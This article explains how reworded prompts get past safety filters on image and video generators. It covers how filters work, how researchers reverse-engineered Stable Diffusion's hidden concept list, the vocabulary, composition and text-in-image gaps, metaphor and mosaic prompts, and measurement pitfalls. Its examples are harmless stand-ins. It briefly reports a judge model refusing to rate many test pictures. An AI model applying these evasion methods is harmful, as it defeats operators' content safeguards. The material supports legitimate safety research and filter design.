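# Prompt changes that evade safety filters in text-to-image and text-to-video systems

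## How image and video services screen requests

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. A text-to-video model generates a short video clip from a prompt, now often with sound. Companies such as OpenAI and Google offer these models as online services, under rules that typically forbid sexual content, graphic violence, hate and the promotion of self-harm. They enforce these rules with automatic checks around the model. A prompt filter checks the prompt before the model generates anything, and an output filter checks the finished picture or clip before the user sees it. A jailbreak is a request that gets forbidden content out of a service despite its safeguards.

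A small change of wording is often enough to make either sort of filter fail. This happens because of what the filters measure, which is easier to understand with some knowledge of how the models turn words into pictures.

### From words to pictures

Neural networks work on numbers, so a text encoder, itself a neural network, first converts the prompt. It splits the text into words and word fragments and outputs vectors, or long lists of numbers, called embeddings. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. For example, the embedding of "a kitten on a sofa" is close to that of "a young cat on a couch" and far from that of "a diesel engine".

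CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021, has a second half that embeds pictures in the same space as text. Its training, as Ozoani, in *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, describes it, maximises the similarity of pictures and texts that belong together, so a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

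cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A diffusion model usually generates the picture. In training, engineers add random noise to a very large number of captioned pictures, and the network learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture and the embedding of its caption. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, typically a few dozen times, until a clean picture remains. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, compare this process to erosion in reverse. The network uses the prompt's embedding at every step, which steers the picture toward what the prompt describes.

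Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022, is the best documented case. CompVis, the research group that published its code, lists three parts in version 1: a CLIP text encoder, a denoising network with 860 million parameters, and an autoencoder that shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight. A 512 by 512 pixel picture is therefore a 64 by 64 grid during denoising, and the autoencoder expands it at the end. A video diffusion model denoises a stack of frames together so that objects keep their shape from one frame to the next.

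Some newer services do not have a separate image model. OpenAI built image generation into its GPT-4o chat model, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Filters still surround the generator, and the description below applies to both designs.

### One request, start to finish

People who write about forbidden content often use a harmless stand-in. Dong and colleagues illustrate their paper with cats and dogs, pretending that a service bans them. A user of a service that bans cats might type "a lighthouse keeper reading by the window at dusk".

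The prompt filter finds no request for a cat and accepts the prompt. The text encoder embeds it, and the generator turns random noise into a picture of a keeper in an armchair. Suppose the picture also shows a cat on the windowsill, because many of the cosy windows in the training data had one. The output filter detects the cat, so the service discards the picture and shows the user an error message. On a second attempt, the generator starts from different noise and produces a picture without a cat, which passes the output filter.

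The *Veo 3 Tech Report*, on one of Google's video models, gives the example of a user who asks for a video of a civil conflict. The model could fulfil that request in many acceptable ways, but it could also produce an extremely violent clip. Checking the prompt cannot show in advance which the user will get.

In symbols, let p be the prompt, z the random noise and G the generator. Let A(p) equal 1 if the prompt filter accepts and 0 if it refuses, and let B do the same for the output. The service is then the function

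S(p, z) = G(p, z) if A(p) = 1 and B(G(p, z)) = 1; otherwise a refusal.

A forbidden picture reaches the user only when both filters accept. If the prompt filter is right to accept, as with the lighthouse keeper, the output filter's mistake alone is enough. Refusals can look arbitrary from outside because B depends on z, so the same words may fail once and succeed later, even if A is a fixed rule that gives the same answer each time.

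*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages: a keyword check on the prompt, a check on the prompt's meaning, the generator, and a check on the output. The paper presents this sequence as an abstraction, since companies do not publish their exact designs. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) groups filters with two other safeguards: red-teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that break a system, and unlearning, which removes a concept from the generator itself.

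### How each kind of filter decides

A keyword list is the oldest and simplest method. The program compares the prompt with a list of banned words and phrases and refuses the request if it finds a match. This takes almost no computing power, and an operator can add a word within minutes of a complaint. But the program checks only spelling, so a list that includes "cat" will block a request for a hospital's CAT scanner unless somebody has written an exception, and it will accept "a small animal that purrs".

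A trained text classifier learns from examples instead of relying on a list. Engineers collect prompts, label each as acceptable or not, and train a network to output a score between 0 and 1. The filter refuses a request when its score passes a threshold. The classifier can catch phrasing that no list contains if the training data included something similar. Lowering the threshold stops more forbidden requests but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks.

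A filter that compares embeddings doesn't need to be trained on labelled prompts. The operator embeds a few forbidden concepts once and stores the vectors. The filter embeds each new prompt, computes its cosine similarity to every stored vector, and refuses the prompt if any similarity is above a set threshold. An encoder like CLIP maps text and images into the same space, so the same stored vectors can also screen images.

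A guard model is a language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, used as a filter. It receives the operator's written policy along with the prompt or image and returns a verdict, sometimes after written reasoning. Guard models are the most flexible kind of filter because the operator can change the policy by editing a document. They can also take context into account, so they should handle the CAT scanner example correctly. They are slower and more expensive than the other kinds.

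Services commonly screen finished pictures with an image classifier trained on pictures labelled safe or unsafe. Dong and colleagues cite the official demo of Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, as an example. NudeNet is a public image classifier for nudity, and researchers often use it to score their experiments.

The basic way to screen a video is to run an image check on frames from the clip and block the clip if any frame fails. Checking more frames raises the chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless frame in a thousand, and errors in different frames were independent, a check of 100 frames would block nearly 10 per cent of harmless clips. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike and their errors are not independent, but operators still have a reason to set a laxer threshold for each frame than for a single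 picture. Checking individual frames also misses speech, which needs a transcript, and can miss events that unfold over several seconds, which need some description of the scene as a whole.

### Stable Diffusion's original checker

The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion in August 2022 is the only widely used filter that has ever been open to inspection down to its individual thresholds. It is now of historical interest, but it shows how embedding comparison works in practice. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out its logic from the public code because the filter was undocumented.

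The checker ran after generation. It put the finished picture through CLIP's image encoder, which gave a vector of 768 numbers, and computed the cosine similarity between that vector and 17 stored ones. Each stored vector was the embedding of a forbidden word or phrase and had a threshold of its own, between 0.18 and 0.22. If the picture exceeded any of the 17 thresholds, the user got a black square. (The thresholds look low for a scale that goes up to 1, but with CLIP even a picture and its own caption rarely score much above 0.3.)

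Before this test, the checker compared the picture with three further vectors, the "special care concepts", all of which described children. A match made the test stricter by lowering the 17 main thresholds by 0.01, but did not block the picture by itself. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix swaps the match and no-match cases, which contradicts the description in the paper's text. In the example of the ban on cats, with a threshold of 0.19, the checker would pass a picture that scores 0.185 for "cat" but block it if it also matched a special care concept.

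Dong and colleagues class this as a filter on text and image combined, which is true only in the narrow sense that it used the fixed list of concepts as text. It did not use the user's prompt.

The developers published the 17 vectors but not the words behind them. According to documentation later added in Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, this was intentional, and the fuller copy in DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* explains that it was meant to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The developers instead told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit words. The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly by embedding long lists of English words with the same CLIP model, which took about a minute on a rented graphics card. A list later found in an obscure public repository confirmed the result.

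All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex. The checker let violent and gory pictures through because the list didn't cover them. The list was hidden, so an application developer who relied on the checker had no easy way of knowing about this gap.

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker rejected 8 of 15 results, none of them explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it rejected none. They think this happened because CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the stored concepts, an accident of its training data. The test was tiny, but others also reported false positives. The checker blacked out a picture of dolphins that Boykis (2022) wanted for a blog post. Schramowski (2023) decided against using the checker to score experiments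 in *Safe Latent Diffusion* because of its high false positive rate, but still considered it good enough to warn users.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

Rando and colleagues wanted developers to document their safeguards openly and publish known weaknesses. Four years later, the large companies publish system cards or model cards, which accompany a release and describe its tests and safeguards. The amount of information about filters in these cards varies widely.

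OpenAI gives the most detail about its screening. In March 2025, it listed refusals by the chat model, a block on prompts and a block on outputs for GPT-4o's image generation. That September, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) described its video model's checks on the prompt, the video frames, a transcript of the audio and a text description of the scene. The final check included a guard model trained to reason about policy, and the card also mentioned blocklists. OpenAI withdrew Sora 2 on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) page.

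The Sora 2 system card reports test results for the filters that screen generated clips. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model tuned to comply with everything, then applied the filters to the results. The share of unsafe clips they stopped ranged from 95.1 per cent for violence and gore to 99.7 per cent for self-harm. Self-harm also had the highest false-positive rate, with 5.4 per cent of harmless clips blocked, compared with 0.9 per cent for extremism and hate. A stricter threshold for self-harm could explain both figures, but the card does not give the thresholds.

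OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports results for each screening layer separately. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures, let the model generate pictures from them, and had a judge model decide ten times whether each picture was forbidden. OpenAI then worked out which of the forbidden pictures each layer would have caught. The system can reason and use tools before it draws in "thinking" mode, but not in "instant" mode.

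| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged forbidden | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the output check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the output check missed 87 forbidden pictures, and the prompt check would have stopped 60 of them. The other 27 would have slipped past both. If the two checks' errors were unrelated, that number would have been about 20, so a request that gets past one check is somewhat more likely to get past the other.

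Both filters did markedly worse in thinking mode, yet in both modes just under 1 per cent of all pictures were forbidden and undetected. OpenAI attributes the similar result to the thinking model turning many bad requests into safe pictures by itself. This leaves fewer forbidden pictures for the filters to detect, though those seem harder to catch.

By September 2026, OpenAI had changed the first check. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes language-model policy checks on the request, where the April card described "safety classifiers". As before, a reasoning model then monitors both the inputs to the generator and the finished picture. On a new set of adversarial prompts, forbidden pictures got through in 1.09 per cent of cases for the larger of two new models and 1.41 per cent for the other, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0. None of these differences is statistically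 significant.

For sexual content, the larger model produced a safe picture 10.4 per cent of the time, and the filters blocked 89.1 per cent of requests. For violence, it produced a safe picture 83.1 per cent of the time, and the filters blocked 16.3 per cent. The low overall figure therefore depends mainly on the filters for sexual content and largely on the generator's own behaviour for violence. OpenAI cautions in both cards that such prompts are very different from ordinary traffic. It also wrote the prompts and chose the grading itself. It has since added a card for Images 2.6 to its index, *Deployment safety*.

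Google publishes more about what developers will encounter than about how its filters are designed. For Veo, Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* explain that an error message means the input triggered a filter. If a developer receives fewer videos than requested, the output check removed some. Numeric support codes identify the category, such as violence, hate, celebrity or child. The guidelines do not state what kind of filter produces any of the codes, or how often it errs.

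Google DeepMind's model cards give even less detail on this point. *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists dataset filtering, several kinds of training and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering", and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives the same list. For video, *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) mentions "advanced production filters" and an invisible watermark called SynthID. The watermark helps people identify a clip as AI-generated after it has left the service, but it does not block anything. To find out how well Google's filters work, outsiders have to send prompts and count how many return an image or video.

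## What a prompt perturbation is and why filters miss it

A prompt perturbation is a change of wording that brings a prompt filter's score below the threshold for refusal, while the generator will probably still show the forbidden content. This can work because the filter checks the words of the prompt, but the rule it enforces is usually about what appears in the image or video.

Suppose a service forbids pictures of umbrellas and refuses the prompt "a woman with an umbrella on a wet street". The user then asks for "a woman on a wet street under a small dome of black cloth stretched over thin ribs". The filter accepts this prompt, and the generator draws an umbrella.

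More exactly, let f(p) be the filter's score for a prompt p, and let t be the threshold, so the filter accepts when f(p) < t. Let q(p) be the probability, over the random noise from which the generator starts, that the picture breaks the rule. A reworded prompt p′ is a perturbation of a refused prompt p when

f(p) ≥ t, f(p′) < t and q(p′) ≥ c,

where c is the level that counts as "probably", such as one half. There is a case for setting c much lower, since users can ask again. If a prompt yields a forbidden picture one time in ten, ten independent attempts will yield at least one about 65 per cent of the time.

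The output filter plays no part in this definition. A perturbation becomes a jailbreak only if the picture passes the output check as well.

Researchers often define a successful attack in a way that a program can test. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful when the service returns a picture whose similarity to the original, refused prompt exceeds a threshold of 0.26. This test takes little computation, but a picture can resemble the prompt without breaking the rule. For example, a picture of a woman on a wet street without an umbrella might still score well because most of the scene matches. Estimating q avoids that problem, but a person or a judge model then has to look at each picture and decide whether it breaks the rule.

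### Neighbouring kinds of attack

Gibberish can also satisfy the inequalities above. Some attack programs search for strings whose embedding is close to that of a forbidden request, and *SafeText* (2025) notes that the results may be coherent or nonsensical to a human reader. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, separates coherent text from nonsense fairly well. In a test on OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Zhang and colleagues report average perplexities of 14,550 and 11,857 for two methods that optimise strings, and 49 for their own metaphorical prompts. A filter could refuse text with a perplexity in the thousands and inconvenience few ordinary users. The definition therefore also needs to require that a person can read p′ as language.

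Other attacks change more than the wording. *DTVI* (2026) describes MMA-Diffusion as combining altered prompts with small visual changes meant to mislead the checker that inspects the finished picture. The visual changes alter pixels, so a better prompt filter would not stop them.

A user can also split a request into several prompts, send them in separate conversations, and assemble the forbidden result from the permissible answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call these "mosaic prompts" in *LLM Censorship*. On the umbrella-free service, a user could generate a picture of a cloth canopy on Monday and one of a curved wooden handle on Tuesday, then combine them in an image editor. Neither picture breaks the rule, so q is near zero for both prompts and neither prompt is a perturbation.

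Retraining an open model changes the generator itself. The models tested in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) include several that hobbyists had fine-tuned in ways that bypass the original content restrictions. Retraining can weaken safeguards even when that isn't the aim. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small collection of attractive and entirely safe pictures, and the share of unsafe results on their mostly adversarial test prompts rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent.

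NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI systems partly by when they occur in the system's life and by what the attacker knows and can do. A prompt perturbation occurs after deployment and requires only the ability to type, so it is the attack most widely available to customers of a commercial service.

### Three gaps between filter and generator

Describing an umbrella as a cloth dome on thin ribs can evade the filter because the operator built the filter around the word "umbrella" and related words, while the generator learned from millions of captioned pictures what umbrellas look like. A description of the object's appearance can therefore lead the generator to produce it without using words close to those in the filter's list or training data. Adding synonyms to the list helps only a little, because an object has a few names but can be described in almost unlimited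 ways.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of this gap. It reports on a 2023 public contest to find prompts that seemed safe but produced unsafe pictures, and compares automatic text classifiers with trained human raters. Among the prompts that raters considered unsafe, the classifiers most often missed those that used coded language or described harmless things that resemble forbidden ones.

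The size of the gap also depends on how well the generator interprets prompts. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models that generate pictures, with all external safeguards switched off. They chose 50 unsafe prompts with complicated language from 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Stable Diffusion models produced garbled pictures for 80 and 66 per cent of these prompts, against at most 4.5 per cent for the other models. Replacing the unsafe words with harmless ones barely changed the Stable Diffusion figures, so those models were failing to parse the sentences rather than suppressing unsafe content.

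A moderation classifier rated 99.4 per cent of the garbled pictures from unsafe prompts as safe, so the models' failure to understand those prompts had acted as an accidental safeguard. When the researchers translated another set of unsafe prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models produced no unsafe pictures, while several multimodal models still did. An operator who installs a more capable generator behind an unchanged filter may therefore unknowingly widen the gap between what the generator understands and what the filter catches.

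In a gap of composition, the parts of a prompt are harmless separately but not in combination. An example is "commuters in bowler hats on a London street in heavy rain, each with one fist raised at chest height, their shoulders perfectly dry". No phrase names or describes an umbrella, but the rain, raised fists and dry shoulders together make umbrellas the obvious way to complete the scene. A filter that checks each phrase separately would miss this. A filter that averages the embeddings of all the words, like the prompt classifier in *InGuard* (2026), a safety system from the Chinese company Alibaba, can still recognise the general subject but may lose some of what the words imply together.

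Friedrich and colleagues provide the best evidence that generators compose in this way. They trained a model from scratch on 6.69 million pictures that had all passed four separate safety classifiers. The model still produced unsafe pictures for 13.6 per cent of the test prompts. Grading errors can't explain much of this, since the classifier that graded the results flagged only about 1 per cent of pictures from the test set's safe prompts in the main experiments. The researchers conclude that the generator can assemble unsafe scenes from individually safe material.

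However, outsiders find this gap hard to identify. Participants in the 2023 contest labelled 164 of their submissions as unsafe combinations of safe concepts, but only one submission received that label from at least three of the five raters.

A filter can miss forbidden content that reaches the user in a form the filter does not check. Suppose the rule bans the word "umbrella" as well as the object, and a user requests a shop front whose sign names the thing people most often leave on trains. The generator paints UMBRELLAS above the door. The text filter finds no match because the word never appeared in the prompt, and an image classifier trained on photographs of umbrellas does not detect the lettering. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found that existing mitigations often failed to keep offensive words out of pictures. Video with sound adds another medium to check.

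A single prompt can exploit several gaps at once, but separating them is useful because their remedies differ. Vocabulary gaps need better training examples, composition gaps need reasoning about the whole scene, and medium gaps need a text reader on the output side.

### Where metaphorical prompts fall

Metaphor combines vocabulary and composition. A figurative phrase hints at the subject, and the surrounding scene makes clear what it refers to. In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues examined how text filters handle such prompts. They studied only the sexual category, using 100 sexual prompts, 100 safe prompts and 100 metaphorical prompts from their own attack system. They made the safe prompts by having Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, remove the explicit descriptions from the sexual ones.

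They passed all 300 prompts through two widely used text classifiers for sexual content and plotted the resulting embeddings with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data onto a plane and tries to keep neighbouring points close together. The metaphorical prompts formed a cluster apart from both the sexual and the safe ones. The researchers infer that metaphorical prompts evade the filter because they lie outside the patterns the classifiers learned.

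A t-SNE plot is weak support for a claim about distance. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance between points doesn't change the result. So for any data set with clear clusters, another with almost no separation gives an identical plot. The paper measures separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for clusters that barely separate. A plot that scores 1 can come from data that scores arbitrarily close to 0.

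Earlier work has proved that well-separated, roughly spherical clusters will show up in a t-SNE plot. The plot of the 300 prompts is therefore what we would expect if the metaphorical prompts were far from the others, but it could also result from a tiny difference. The curve marking each classifier's decision boundary calls for the same caution, because the real boundary lies in the original space and a two-dimensional plot can't reproduce it faithfully.

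The choice of prompts is a separate problem. The safe prompts are edited copies of the sexual ones, so the two groups probably share topics, length and style. The metaphorical prompts came from a system that searches fiction for imagery, so they might cluster together because they are literary, regardless of what they hint at. The attack system also favours prompts predicted to pass filters, which already separates them somewhat from the sexual group. A useful control would be 100 metaphorical prompts about harmless subjects from the same system. If they fell in the same cluster as the original metaphorical prompts, the plot would show that the classifiers respond to style.

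If the perturbed prompts landed in a region of their own, a classifier could learn to recognise them from examples, which would help defenders.

In a second, more informative test, the researchers asked four large language models to estimate the probability that each prompt was sexual, and averaged five runs per prompt. Sexual prompts scored near 1 and safe prompts near 0. Scores for the metaphorical prompts varied widely but fell mostly in the middle of the scale, and statistical tests placed them between 0.2 and 0.7 for all four models.

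Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that even advanced language models cannot reliably detect the prompts. But a score of 0.4 does not mean the models judged the prompts safe. With a threshold of 0.2, they would probably have caught most of the metaphorical prompts in this sample and blocked few of the safe ones. The effect of such a threshold on ordinary prompts involving poetry, fashion or figure drawing is unknown, because the safe set was not designed to include harmless prompts that are hard to tell from harmful ones.

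### Can a filter that reads only the prompt be enough?

The simplest argument that it can't be enough has three premises:

1. The rule forbids certain pictures, whatever words led to them.
2. Some prompts lead to a forbidden picture with one sample of random noise and a permitted picture with another.
3. A filter that reads only the prompt has to give the same verdict for all of those samples.

Any such filter will therefore make mistakes. If it accepts prompt p, a share q(p) of the pictures will be forbidden. If it refuses p, a share 1 − q(p) of the pictures it blocks would have been acceptable. Even a filter that understands the text perfectly has an error rate of at least the smaller of q(p) and 1 − q(p). For a prompt that yields an umbrella 30 per cent of the time, the minimum error rate is 30 per cent.

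The first premise holds for most content rules, although an operator can also forbid the request itself. The second has direct support from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the same metaphorical prompts with different random seeds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, another open model, and got explicit nudity from some seeds but not others. The third premise is true by construction.

The argument shows only that a text-only filter cannot be both safe and unobtrusive on ambiguous prompts. An operator who cares only about keeping umbrellas out could still refuse every prompt with more than a 1 per cent chance of producing one, but this would also block harmless requests. The limitation matters more for services that receive many ambiguous prompts.

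Filters may also miss harmful prompts because they have less computing power than the model. A filter has to use much less computing power than the model it protects, or it would double the cost of the service, so the model may be able to extract a meaning that the filter can't. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) turn this argument into a theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. In their construction, an attacker hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and obeys the request, while a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

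The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, and it proves only that some language models have no adequate prompt filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. An ordinary diffusion model does not solve puzzles before generating an image. Systems that reason at length about a request before generating an image are closer to the theorem's setting, though prompts that evade filters through ordinary description don't need cryptography.

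Glukhov and colleagues had earlier used Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program described in a prompt will behave acceptably. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and bounded inputs, and their separate impossibility proof covers only outputs. These results are good reasons to distrust a guarantee, but they give little indication of how often a filter on an image service will fail.

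A filter could try to predict the picture a prompt is likely to produce. If it estimated q(p) accurately and used that estimate as its score, there would be no prompt perturbations, since they exist only where the score is low and q is high. InGuard moves in that direction by classifying embeddings from the generator's own text encoder, so it works from the same representation that steers the picture. It still checks the partly generated picture, because some risky content may survive the earlier stages in subtle or implicit forms.

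*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) reports that a generator's internal activations carry strong safety information early in generation, and that a simple linear classifier can detect it. This supports the idea of prediction, but the signal appears only after generation has begun, so a guard that uses it needs more than the prompt. Better prediction from text alone can close the vocabulary and composition gaps, but it cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the noise.

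Another objection is that a prompt's intent is sometimes clear even when no single word is suspicious. In the 2023 contest, the text classifiers passed 504 prompts, about a third of those submitted, that the human raters did not consider safe. Raters judged the resulting picture unsafe in 86.7 per cent of those cases. People evidently noticed something that the classifiers of the time missed, and a modern guard model might detect it too.

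However, the raters assessed each prompt and its picture in the same task, so the picture may have influenced how they read the words. Another 657 prompts seemed safe to both the raters and the classifiers, but 64.1 per cent of them came with a picture the raters judged unsafe. A filter that judged intent would therefore have stopped many of the contest's prompts but let many more through. None of these percentages describes normal use, because participants submitted only pictures they considered harmful.

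### Sincere requests and accidents

The definition does not depend on the user's motive, which is awkward when the user is sincere. Suppose a curator on the umbrella-free service wants an illustration in the style of Renoir's painting *The Umbrellas*. The filter blocks the title, so the curator describes the canopies instead and gets the picture. If the rule has an exception for art, the picture was already allowed, and the rewording only corrected a false positive. If there is no exception, the new prompt is a perturbation, even though its purpose is respectable. The same applies to a doctor who rephrases a request for an anatomical drawing.

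Anyone measuring evasion therefore needs to start with the written rule, including its exceptions. *OVERT* (2025) addresses the opposite error with a set of harmless prompts that image systems are likely to refuse. InGuard's benchmark shows how much can depend on one line of the policy. It forbids five cartoon characters, including the robot cat Doraemon, but counts "a round blue robot animal without ears" as a harmless request for a lookalike. If the policy also banned lookalikes, the same prompt would be a clear example of the vocabulary gap.

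Accidents differ because they involve no earlier refusal and no change of wording. OpenAI has used "spurious content" to mean forbidden material produced from a prompt that is neither explicit nor suggestive. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses 50 short prompts that are linguistically innocent but known to reliably produce nude pictures. These prompts have low scores and a high q, so they expose the same weakness in the filter as a perturbation does, and an output filter has to catch both. Accidents appear to be rare with other innocent prompts. Friedrich and colleagues found a rate of about 1 per cent for safe prompts, even when nearly a tenth of the training pictures were unsafe, and they regard it as classifier noise.

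*DataPerf* (2022), which describes an early design for the contest, separates seemingly benign prompts from intentionally subversive ones. That distinction was hard to apply from the wording alone. Participants labeled 754 submissions as using no particular attack, but a majority of raters agreed for only 342. The order of requests is better evidence. If a user is refused and then describes the same scene within a minute, that suggests they knew about the rule, although, as with the curator, it doesn't reveal why they wanted the picture.

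## Measuring evasion in the laboratory and in commercial services

A single altered prompt that produces a forbidden picture proves that a service's filters can fail, but it is harder to establish how often they do. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) cite published success rates of 86 and 31 per cent against OpenAI's DALL·E 3, but they got 0 per cent when they ran three other published methods on it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers count and in who or what decides that a picture breaks the rule.

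### What each rate counts

The bypass rate is the share of altered prompts, or of finished outputs, that a single filter lets through. For the whole service, the attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests that pass every filter and yield forbidden content. Researchers measure the false positive rate on harmless requests or outputs.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these can be. A tester sends altered prompts to the umbrella-free service, and the prompt filter accepts 90 per cent of them. Of the pictures that the generator then makes, 60 per cent show an umbrella, and the output filter misses 40 per cent of those. With one picture per prompt, the attack success rate is

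0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216, or 21.6 per cent.

Now suppose the tester generates four pictures from each prompt and counts a success if any of them gets through. The prompt filter gives the same verdict every time, so its 90 per cent applies only once. Each picture from an accepted prompt has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 chance of being a success, which gives

0.9 × (1 − (1 − 0.24)⁴) ≈ 0.60, or 60 per cent.

An honest author could report 90, 40, 22 or 60 per cent for the same service, depending on the definition.

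The 60 per cent figure is also an upper limit, because it assumes that every accepted prompt is equally likely to work. If 24 per cent of accepted prompts succeeded every time and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 21.6 per cent regardless of the number of attempts. Real prompts fall between these two cases, so converting a one-sample rate into a four-sample rate requires the results for each prompt.

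The false positive rate can't be compared directly with either of the other measures. A filter that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100 per cent. Even a small false positive rate can mean many blocked users, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a filter is meant to block requests for umbrellas, which make up 100 of 100,000 requests. If it catches 90 of them and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it will also block 999 harmless requests, or about eleven for every umbrella request it stops.

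Auditors ordinarily measure evasion by counting how often prompts produce the forbidden material. They cannot do this for content that is illegal to create even in a test, such as sexual images of children, so they have to look for that capability indirectly.

### Judge models and their errors

Experiments produce thousands of pictures, so researchers usually use a judge model to decide which ones are forbidden. The judge can flag a picture that is allowed or miss one that is forbidden. False alarms lower its precision, the share of flagged pictures that are forbidden, and misses lower its recall, the share of forbidden pictures that it flags.

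Kharlapenko and colleagues at the AI company White Circle checked several automatic judges against human labels. Team members labelled about 1,300 pictures as harmless or weak, borderline, or explicit violations, and counted only explicit violations as forbidden. They also wrote strict criteria for each category, revised them in pilot runs, then froze them and gave them to Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which served as an automatic judge.

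One set held 189 pictures from DALL·E 3, of which people considered 53 to be forbidden nudity. The paper gives precision and recall, from which these counts follow:

| Judge | Pictures flagged | Correctly flagged | Forbidden pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 6 | 4 | 49 |
| InternVL2 | 120 | 42 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, strict criteria | 55 | 37 | 16 |

NudeNet, the public nudity classifier, found only 8 per cent of the violations in pictures from DALL·E 3, so relying on it would make the service look almost perfectly safe. InternVL2, an open vision-language model, would make DALL·E 3 look more than twice as bad as it was. NudeNet found 55 per cent of the violations in pictures from Leonardo.ai, a much more permissive service, probably because a strict output filter removes the pictures that classifiers recognise easily and leaves the ones they tend to miss. If so, a classifier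 that resembles the filter will also miss the violations that the filter lets through.

False alarms distort results more when an attack program uses the judge's scores to improve its prompts. If the judge misclassifies large mushrooms as umbrellas, the program will shift toward prompts that produce mushrooms, and its measured success rate will rise even if no image contains an umbrella. Kharlapenko and colleagues found this pattern when they rescored earlier methods. One method succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts according to its own judge, but on only 5 of 75 according to the calibrated one.

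For another method, they report a drop from 52 per cent to 0.3 per cent, which exaggerates the effect. The first figure is 17 of 33 prompts, while the second is 3 of 990 pictures. Three pictures can come from at most three prompts, so the rate counted by prompt fell from 52 per cent to 9 per cent or less. That is still a large drop, but as many as 3 of the 17 successful prompts may still work, whereas the reported percentages suggest that fewer than one in a hundred would.

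The threshold at which a score counts as a violation matters nearly as much as the choice of judge. On a set of 582 labelled pictures, Gemini had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.84 with a threshold of 0.7. At 0.8, precision rose to 0.95 and recall fell to 0.39. For the DALL·E 3 pictures in that set, recall dropped from 0.77 to 0.09, so the higher threshold would have missed nearly every violation. Some newer models were unusable as judges because their own safeguards stopped them from rating many pictures. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to rate 242 of the 582.

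Human judgments also varied. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hate. Gemini had a detailed rubric and the annotators did not, so some of Gemini's "errors" may reflect a difference in definition. The annotators were also members of the team and had an interest in the outcome, so independent raters would have been better. Even so, most earlier work on picture filters involved much less checking.

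### Judging video from still frames

Researchers commonly judge a video by extracting still frames and showing them to a vision-language model. Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *T2VSafetyBench*, used this method for an early safety benchmark of text-to-video models. Its final version has 14 risk categories in four groups:

- **Content:** pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore and disturbing content.
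- **Law and rights:** public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, and copyright and trademarks.
- **Society:** illegal activities and misinformation.
- **Time:** sequences of actions, transformations, and linked elements such as subtitles, where each frame is harmless but the clip as a whole is not.

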